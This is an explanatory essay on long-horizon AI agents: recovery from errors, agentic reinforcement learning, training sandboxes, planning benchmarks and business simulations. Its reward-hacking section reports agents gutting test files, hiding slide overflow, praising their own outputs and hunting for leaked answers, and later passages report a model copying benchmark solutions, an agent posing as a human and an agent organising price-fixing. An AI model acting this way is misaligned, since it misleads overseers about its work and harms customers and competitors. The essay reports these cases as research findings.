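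The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues cite results from an early coding agent in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder files may explain part of this drop. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlation between errors. But if the average error rate stayed the same, correlation alone would make success fall more slowly, because errors that cluster in a few runs leave more runs with none. The faster fall suggests that the error rate rises during a run.

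Agents recover best from mistakes that produce a visible signal. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival environment, most agents eventually recovered from explicit error messages but lost track of details when no message prompted them. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the original error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but it does show that they don't always correct an error when they have evidence of it.

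Recovery rates also depend on how much repair counts as recovery. *SecondChance* (2026) separates correcting a mistake from recovering completely. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs, or 27% with a repair plan. In one of the paper's environments, 40 of 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place.

### Coding agents since November 2025

Software suits tool use because tests and error messages reveal many mistakes immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 made Claude Code reliable enough for Willison to use every day, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex models, released the same month, did much the same for Codex. He writes that many developers experimented with the tools in December and were ready to use them for real work by January.

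This is one developer's account, but benchmark results are consistent with it. Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 96.9%. Comparing these scores with Opus 4.5's 55.4% on the original benchmark would exaggerate the progress, because Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, many of which had rejected correct solutions. They also cut off internet access after one leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved.

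Each of these tasks starts from code that people wrote, and a grader checks the result once. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, without telling them whether their earlier work had passed. Each request built on code the agent had already written. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains.

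A 95% success rate compounded over 20 steps predicts that 0.95²⁰ = 36% of chains will contain no mistake, and 39% did. By the end, 51% of chains were correct because the agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes, though they eventually got only 14–33% of the failed tests to pass. They treated a request as finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed the mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge finished code, the models were right 53% of the time.

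When Cuadron and Gupta had verified the earlier work, agents built on their own code almost as successfully as on code written by people, within 4 points for every model, so poor code was not the main problem. Telling an agent only that verification had failed and allowing it one repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test by 3 to 9 points.

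## How are models trained to act over many steps?

DeepSeek-R1 learned through RL to recheck its own reasoning, but it wrote each attempt in one pass, so it got no practice at reacting to a failed command. Developers now provide that practice through what researchers call agentic RL, in which the model calls tools and sees their results during training. The model makes dozens of calls on a task, a program scores the final result, and training then makes the successful runs more likely.

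### A decision process with a partial view

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe RL on single answers as a decision process with only one step. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the attempt then ends. In agentic RL the attempt has many steps, and the agent sees only part of the state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t = O(s_t)$$

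Here $s_t$ is the full state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $o_t$ is what the agent observes. When the agent repairs the accounting program, the state is everything on the machine, including files the agent has never opened, while an observation is only the text that the last command printed. AlphaGo, by contrast, observed the whole board at every move.

The agent therefore has to use some of its actions to gather information. Opening `ledger.py` doesn't repair anything, and training will make the agent more likely to open it only if runs that include this step succeed more often.

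The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected total reward over an attempt of $T$ steps:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a success at the hundredth step is worth 0.37 of a success at the first, so the model has an incentive to finish quickly.

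### Training only on the model's own tokens

The record of an attempt is one long stream of tokens, and the model wrote only some of them. The harness added the file contents, error messages and test results. Developers leave the added tokens out of the update by giving each token a mask:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{k} m_{i,k}\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid y_{i,<k})}{\partial \theta}$$

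where $y_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th token of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage, as in GRPO. The mask $m_{i,k}$ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the harness added it. The model still reads the masked tokens as input. Without the mask, a successful repair that ends in "41 passed" would train the model to write "41 passed" itself, and it might then invent test results instead of running the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a way to keep track of all this with an unmodified coding harness. A small program between the harness and the model records every token, its probability and the mask.

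The recorded probabilities matter because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to work in a terminal, but their runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. They stabilised training by using a more precise number format in the network's last layer, ignoring tokens on which the two probabilities differed too much, and making more attempts per task. The team was surprised that more reliable sandboxes also helped, sometimes allowing a run to continue smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

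### Which step deserves the credit?

*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes out GRPO token by token, with the same advantage for every token in an attempt. In the accounting repair, the bad edit that would have dropped the first invoice of every file therefore gets the same advantage as the edit that corrected it. Lambert puts these trajectories at 100,000 to a million tokens each, with a single reward for the whole trajectory.

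Training separates good steps from bad ones by comparing many attempts. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and 8 succeed, so that each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If 6 of the successes and 9 of the failures ran all the tests before finishing, running the tests gets a net push of 6 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about +5.2. Listing the project's files, which all 32 attempts did, gets 8 × 1.73 − 24 × 0.58, or roughly zero. The method needs many attempts, and each may take dozens of calls.

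A developer can add smaller rewards for progress along the way. The reward function in Zhang and colleagues' survey gives one reward for completing the task, another for progress at a particular step, and zero otherwise. For the bug fix, the agent might get a small reward for writing a test that reproduces the crash. The agent may learn to collect the small rewards without finishing the task, so the developer has to choose the steps carefully. Ivison and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding only the outcome and relying on groups of 32 attempts.

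If every attempt at a task fails, there is no successful step to credit, so developers use curricula, which match the difficulty of the tasks to the model. Ivison and colleagues generated tasks ranging from a few shell commands to workflows of 30 to 60, and the developer can give any level more weight. They also dropped every group in which all attempts got the same reward. All attempts failed in roughly 40% of groups, so this discarded many attempts, but they didn't have to check beforehand which tasks were solvable.

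Developers can also train the model to imitate successful trajectories, usually before RL begins. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a large pipeline for synthesising such data, followed by RL in real and synthetic environments. The benefit depends on the starting model. Ivison and colleagues found that existing collections of trajectories raised the scores of the older Qwen 3 8B by up to 9 points but lowered those of Qwen 3.5 by up to 10, probably because Qwen 3.5 was already better at the tasks.

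Imitation can help after RL too. When a company trains one model on many kinds of environment, each batch contains only a few examples of each kind. According to Lambert, NVIDIA dealt with this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by training a specialist for each domain with RL and then distilling the specialists into one model. In this form of distillation, the general model makes its own attempts and learns to match the specialist's probabilities at every token, which gives it far more feedback than one score per attempt. The general model scored 34.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after supervised training, 44.5% after RL and 54.0% after distillation, compared with the specialist's 50.0%.

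### What an environment contains

A training environment combines a task, a sandbox and an automatic checker. For the accounting bug, the task is the user's one-line report. The sandbox is an isolated computer that holds the project and the libraries it needs. The checker runs tests that the agent can't see, including one that imports an empty file. Every attempt starts in a fresh copy of the sandbox, so that no attempt begins with the bug already fixed.

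When DeepSeek trained R1, slow tests kept it from applying much RL to software. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform the company has since built for running sandboxes. Ordinary containers, which are isolated but share the host's operating system, handle most software repair. Small virtual machines suit security tasks, and full virtual machines run systems such as Android. One unit of about 160 machines serves some 3 million sandboxes a day and has run about 380,000 at once. A single training or evaluation job may request 32,000 sandboxes.

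Running this many sandboxes is feasible because each one spends most of its time waiting for the model to write the next command, so one machine can hold up to 3,200 containers. But a sandbox's files and memory must be preserved while it waits. When the scheduler takes the GPUs away in the middle of an attempt, DeepSeek's platform pauses the sandboxes and keeps the record of the attempt outside the training job, so the job can reconnect later and continue.

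Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) needed similar infrastructure. Lambert notes that its report has one sentence on the RL algorithm and about seven pages on environments and sandboxes. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training, and they sat idle for up to 98% of their lifetimes. Some contained imitations of email, note-taking and chat services, where one attempt could take thousands of tool calls. Moonshot also varied the harness during training because a model trained in only one harness can overfit to it.

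### Producing environments by the thousand

People can't write this many environments by hand, so developers have language models write them. Ivison and colleagues sampled properties for each task, such as its domain, required skills, difficulty and the kind of user who might ask for it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then wrote the instructions, files, tests and sandbox setup. Another model looked for faulty tests and repaired those it could. The team discarded environments whose tests couldn't be repaired, which left 13,565.

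In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated 3,255 tasks in a similar way but kept only those they had shown to be solvable. At DeepSeek, agents build environments interactively in the same sandboxes that training uses. When a build is ready, the agent saves a snapshot of the disk, which becomes the environment. Huang and colleagues add that the builders work under separate accounts and that the platform clears leftover files, since a builder's notes might contain the answer.

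### Two training studies

Ivison and colleagues ran RL on models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with a reward that depended only on the final state of the sandbox. In the main run, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for 500 training steps, each with 8 tasks and 32 attempts per task, or 128,000 attempts before accounting for those the team dropped. Each attempt could include up to 64 tool calls. The run took one to two days on eight GPU servers, six of which only generated attempts. Renting the sandboxes commercially would have cost about $3,150.

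Gandhi and colleagues used PPO with a single pass-or-fail reward for each attempt. They tested their models on held-out tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, while Ivison and colleagues tested theirs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which other people wrote.

| Study and test | Starting model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, new tasks from the same generator | Llama 3.2, 3B | 4.0% | 18.2% |
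| | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| | Qwen 3, 8B, after SFT | 42.6% | 59.0% |
| Ivison and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.5, 2B | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| | Qwen 3.5, 4B | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| | Qwen 3.5, 9B | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| | Qwen 3.6, 27B | 43.6% | 43.9% |

Much of the difference between the rise from 10.7% to 53.3% and the rise from 20.5% to 29.6% comes from the tests used. The larger rise was measured on new tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, which is the easiest kind of generalisation. When Ivison and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model on Gandhi's tasks, it scored 28.4% on Terminal-Bench, within the margin of error of the 29.6% it reached after training on their own. Gandhi's tasks were much easier, with Gemini 3 Flash solving 92% of them on the first try, against 49% of Ivison's. Because the model soon solved many of the easier tasks every time, the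 team sometimes had to generate seven times the minimum number of attempts to fill a batch.

The quality of the environments matters. Most of the 12 task sets that Ivison and colleagues took from other researchers improved the 9-billion-parameter model, but one lowered its score from 20.5% to 15.9%. The 27-billion-parameter model, which started from a newer and stronger base, did not measurably improve on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same recipe. This fits the idea that useful environments have to get harder as models improve.

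### Simulating the environment with a language model

Some environments are off limits for trial and error, because their actions are irreversible or the software is private. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model takes the place of the environment. It reads the agent's action and writes what a real computer or service would have returned:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t})$$

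Here $c$ is a description of the environment, and the other inputs are all the observations and actions so far. The simulator therefore trains on the very tokens that an agent's training leaves out. It covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, software projects and Android phones, with screens written out as text. The team trained versions with 35 and 397 billion parameters in three stages:

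- **Continued pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token in recorded interactions and in texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. Tools often just repeat their input, so the team counts only 5% of the tokens in such results towards the loss.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to reason about what an action will do before it writes the result. For each of 10,250 cases, a reasoning model wrote three predictions and a judge picked the best. The team kept 7,094 that were good enough.
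- **Reinforcement learning.** The model predicts one step from each of 92,308 trajectories. A language-model judge scores the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. Executable checks provide a second signal for some cases, and the team combines the two at a ratio of 9 to 1.

In the last stage, using several steps from the same trajectory made training collapse quickly, probably because the examples shared so much text.

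The larger simulator scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's own benchmark of 2,170 predictions, up from 54.7 before this training. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. The simulator was weakest at imitating a search engine, where it scored 37.8, because that requires knowing what is on the web.

These scores leave plenty of room for error, so the more important test is whether agents trained inside the simulator do better in real environments. The team generated 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent for everyday digital work such as email and scheduling, and trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the benefit came from the simulator's special training.

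For search, the team had the simulator invent fictional worlds so that the agent had to look things up instead of answering from memory. The simulator could also return incomplete results to force further searches. Agents trained with this controlled simulation scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cautions that the gains from such training shrink unless the simulator is given a detailed starting state. The lead in search is modest, and the company that built the simulator also ran these comparisons.

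### Reward hacking

Models can hack rewards from automatic checkers as well as from learned judges, and an agent has more ways to do this than a model that only writes an answer, because it can edit files, including the tests. According to Lambert, some of Ivison's agents replaced test files with versions that checked nothing. The Chinese developer of GLM-5 trained agents to make slides, and they learned to hide overflowing content so that the slides measured the right shape. The Qwen team's simulator learned to praise its own predictions, with remarks that everything had completed successfully, because the judge then gave higher scores.

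Ivison and colleagues measured how many of their generated tasks an agent could cheat on. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 76.4% as having checkers too weak to enforce the correct solution and 10.9% as exposing the answer in the sandbox. These figures rely on one model's classifications and don't measure how often agents cheated. SWE-Bench Pro V2's team did count actual behaviour and caught copying on 351 of the tasks that one leading model had solved, though this was on a benchmark and not in training.

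Even a rare hack can spread during training. Suppose 31 of 32 attempts at a hard task fail honestly and one passes by tampering with the tests. The tampering attempt gets an advantage of +5.6, the largest possible in a group of 32, so the update strongly reinforces it. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the unrepaired tasks, it scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 29.6% when trained on the repaired ones, a gap about the size of the measurement error. The gap was wider on an easier version of the benchmark, 59.8% against 65.6%, so weak checkers probably did hold the model back.

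Developers mostly respond by restricting what the agent can reach. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's agents searched logs and internal files for leftover answers and looked online for existing implementations of what they were supposed to write. The platform now blocks access to those files and allows only approved sites for each task. NVIDIA deletes the later history of a project, which contains the real fix, and Moonshot pairs each visible checker with a hidden one. Huang and colleagues don't consider the problem solved. They write that checking the final output can't reliably show whether the agent solved the task as intended.

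### Why the method favours checkable work

A run like Ivison's needs a score for more than 100,000 attempts, and the attempts at each task have to start from the same state. This is easy for software, since a program can restore the files and run the tests. In a contract dispute, the outcome may not be known for months, nobody can restart the negotiation 32 times, and two experienced lawyers may disagree about who handled it well. A simulator could make restarts possible, but lawyers might still disagree about how to score the attempts.

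A language model can score such work against a written list of criteria, and the Qwen team relied on this for most of its simulator's reward. The agent may then learn to raise its score without doing better work, as the simulator did, and developers can't optimise against a model judge for as long as they can against a sound test. Partial checks have a different weakness, since a program can measure whether a slide has the right proportions but not whether it is persuasive. GLM-5's training improved the measured proportions.

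Checkable tasks are also the easiest to produce. Ivison and colleagues had their 9-billion-parameter model write its own training tasks, and training on 3,100 of them raised its Terminal-Bench score to 27.3%. They suggest that this works because building a task is often easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. This is true of puzzles and broken programs, whose answers a program can check, but much less so of tasks that call for judgement. The available training environments therefore lean towards checkable tasks. In the earlier collections that Ivison and colleagues compared, a single domain made up 34% to 95% of the tasks, and in several of them that domain was software engineering. Their own collection spreads its tasks evenly over nine domains, but all of them are terminal jobs whose results a program can check.

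## Can these systems plan?

An agent can finish a long job without a plan. The one that repaired the accounting program reacted to each result as it came, and it may never have looked more than one step ahead. AlphaGo did look ahead, trying out possible continuations before each move. Whether language models do anything similar depends on what "planning" means, since people use the word for several abilities. It can mean working out a full sequence of actions for a problem that comes with all its rules, deciding how a sentence will end before writing the words that lead there, or pursuing a goal for months while circumstances change. A system may be good at one of these and poor at another.

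### Problems that come with all their rules

Blocksworld is a toy problem in which one hand rearranges blocks on a table. PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark from Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University, includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompt, which *ARBOR* (2026) reproduces, explains the rules in English. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block or stack it on one. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can't take or stack onto a block that has another on top.

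Suppose that block C sits on block A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Putting B on C immediately meets half the goal but buries A under two blocks. Clearing A and putting it on B meets the other half, but B then has A on top and can't move onto C. A valid plan has to put off both:

| Step | Action | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
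| 2 | Put down C | All three on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million, so checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. An easy method that avoids this search is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block, but finding the shortest plan is much harder.

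GPT-4 found a valid plan for about 35% of the PlanBench problems. It did far worse on Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same problems but changes the names. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The variant in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses meaningless symbols, so "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". A program that searches through legal moves does equally well under any names. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the standard problems and that none reached 5% on the mystery version.

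The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of problems in Blocksworld, a test of rearranging stacks of blocks, and 52.8% in Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same problems by changing the names of objects and actions. On Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, it solved 23.6%. Given impossible problems, it recognised 27% as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong, plan for 54%.

### Kambhampati's case for an outside checker

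Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models retrieve plans rather than construct them. The work of planning generally grows with the size of the problem, but the computation behind each token doesn't, so a model that answers immediately can't be searching and must be recalling something that resembles plans in its training text. The Mystery Blocksworld results fit this account, since new names make the right text harder to recall without making the problem harder.

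He also doubts that a model can check its own plans. In one of his group's tests, GPT-4 solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld problems when it criticised its own attempts, and 88 when the criticism came from VAL, a program that verifies plans. Kambhampati and colleagues turned this into a general design, LLM-Modulo, in 2024. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes the model's role as an approximate source of knowledge whose proposals are checked by external verifiers. The model then revises its plan until the verifier finds no errors. GPT-4 reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds but only about 10% on the mystery version, so a verifier can't make up for a model whose proposals are nearly all bad.

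Another approach leaves the search to conventional software. The model translates the problem into PDDL, a formal language for describing actions, starting states and goals, and a planning program finds the solution. *SokoBench* (2026) tried this on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and found it considerably slower than letting the model reason alone. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) instead had models criticise their own plans and reported gains.

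### What the newest models solve

The best recent test is much harder than PlanBench. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and VAL checked every plan. Three conventional planning programs had 30 minutes per task. The team then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string.

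| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The tasks were new and many were enormous, so Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have been retrieving whole plans, but it may have retrieved strategies. In Blocksworld it often used the textbook method of putting everything on the table first, and its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains under their random names. However, the random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains and by seven in the four it didn't recognise, so recognition explains little of its success.

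Kambhampati's point about computation is also weaker for reasoning models, because they can write more tokens for harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

These results count any valid plan as a success, whatever its length. Conventional planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan, and they typically need seconds on a single processor. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. It solved all 45 tasks in one of these but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

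The newest PlanBench figures are harder to interpret. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems, three times each. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% on its own. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% on its own and 100% when it translated the problems for an outside planner. But the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% over four PlanBench domains, against about 28% for GPT-5.4. That gap is implausible as a measure of ability, and may come from the models' settings or the grading. Another language model judged whether each answer matched a reference plan, but a problem can have many valid plans, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong.

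The argument for an outside checker has held up better than the claim that models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user without VAL would have had no sure way to tell which ones. A coding agent that runs tests already follows Kambhampati's design, using the test suite as a partial verifier.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

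Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 got 18.2% of its attempts right with eight disks, which take 255 moves, and none with nine. Giving models the algorithm barely helped. Models failed at river crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The Apple team concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity.

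The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who drafted it with the model Claude Opus and later called it a joke that had gone viral. Its objections still deserve an answer:

- **Output limits.** Some puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take some 330,000 tokens, well over the limit of 64,000 for two of the models. Ten disks would take only about 10,000, so the limit doesn't explain failures at eight or nine.
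- **Unsolvable instances.** River crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Apple counted these as failures. This invalidates the scores for the larger puzzles but not the failure with three pairs.
- **Answers as code.** Asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models succeeded with "very high accuracy". The reply describes this as preliminary and gives no number of trials. It shows that the models knew the method, which appears in countless textbooks.

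The reply's strongest point is that a plan's length is not the same as its difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows mechanically from the last, so the puzzle tests careful execution more than planning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also distinguishes long plans that repeat a simple pattern from short Blocksworld plans whose subgoals interfere.

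A small, constant error rate per move would also look like a collapse. If R1's errors were independent, its 18.2% success rate on the 255 moves for eight disks implies that it got 99.3% of individual moves right. The same accuracy over the 511 moves for nine disks would give a success rate of about 3%. R1 failed one disk earlier when Apple's team removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, which shows that random choices weren't the cause. A constant error rate is still possible, because a model's most likely move can also be wrong.

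Later work supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the output limit by letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, but the models still failed at around eight disks. On solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large can only be solved with a boat that holds at least four people, which lets one pair ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution is again repetitive.

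In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They gave each move to a separate model call that received only the current position, and took a vote among several answers. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason why this works. A model that reads its whole record can learn to rely on irrelevant patterns that don't hold in records longer than those in training. Isolating each subproblem removes these patterns. Stronger models need such help less often. In Corrêa's test, GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift-scheduling task.

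### Thinking ahead while writing

Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent possible rhymes for a line of verse before it starts the line, even though it writes one token at a time and could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the model as it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable idea, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

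The active features could have been a side effect, so the team altered them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. The earlier words in the line changed to suit the new ending, so the model was using the end word to choose them. The intervention worked in about 70% of the poems tested.

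Information about later words can also be present because the work a model does for the current word happens to be useful for later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine distinguished this from a model computing something now purely because it will need it later. In small language models they found mostly incidental usefulness, with signs that computing purely for later words increases with size.

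A network can learn to look ahead further. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess program Leela's network, which was trained only on chess, with the program's usual search turned off. In positions with one clearly best line, they could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

The evidence from Claude covers fewer than ten words, and Anthropic's team said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It shows that a model that predicts the next token can still choose an end point before writing the words that lead to it, but not that a model holds the outline of a whole program in its internal activity. Reasoning models have less need to do so, since they can write an outline down and read it back.

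### Running a business for a year

Most tests of agents, including those behind METR's time horizons, end when a task is complete. In a business simulation, time passes and costs build up whether or not the agent acts. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs started this line of work in 2025 with Vending-Bench, in which a model runs one vending machine. Some runs broke down, including one in which the model treated its business as closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them.

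Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the test to a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the average final bank balance over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored $8,018, Claude Opus 5 $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. The leading models used their tools at a steady rate all year and found good prices.

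The best agents can thus stay on a task that derailed their predecessors, but they don't yet perform it especially well. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result, though this isn't an actual player's score. Language models also write the suppliers' replies, as *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes, so results vary by chance between runs.

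*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a firmer comparison. Its agent runs 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with demand based on real sales records. The machines share one warehouse, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The agent competes with a simple program that estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks every week and adjusts prices by trial. Each starts with 40,000 yuan.

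| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Average shelf space filled | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 3,950 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 65% | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 517 |

All 15 model runs made money, but only the three by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. Some of the others did too little. Kimi K3 made about three tool calls a day for 20 machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 left a machine empty on a quarter of the days, often while the warehouse held the right products. DeepSeek's model kept its shelves full but spent much of the profit on visits. It once paid 35 yuan to restock a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day.

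Other failures came from not learning from earlier mistakes. One Kimi run ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, even though one of them wasn't selling and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it. A GLM run tried to distribute 16 units of a product when only three were left, corrected itself, and made the same mistake five days later. Shi and colleagues present these as illustrations and don't say how common such failures are. Their test also used a single simulated world with three runs per model, and several of the models were among the cheaper ones their makers offer.

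Real customers create difficulties mostly absent from the simulations. In Anthropic's San Francisco office, an agent called Claudius ran a shop that at first lost money. It claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in a later trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Better models can pursue profit too aggressively. In a version of Vending-Bench 2 with competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organised price-fixing among its rivals and steered them to expensive suppliers.

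In late 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had models invent and run real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Astra spent very little, made no sales and came first with an average loss of $89. Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost about $203 each. Few new shops make a profit within 77 hours, and no human founders took part for comparison, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents would do over a year.

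## Can they explore an unfamiliar environment and learn from it?

An agent that runs vending machines has to decide whether to restock the drink that sold well last week or try one it has never stocked. The familiar drink brings in a known amount. The new one may sell better, but the agent can find out only by giving it some of the familiar drink's shelf space. Researchers call restocking the familiar drink exploitation and trying the new one exploration. Any system in an unfamiliar environment has to balance the two.

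### The two-armed bandit

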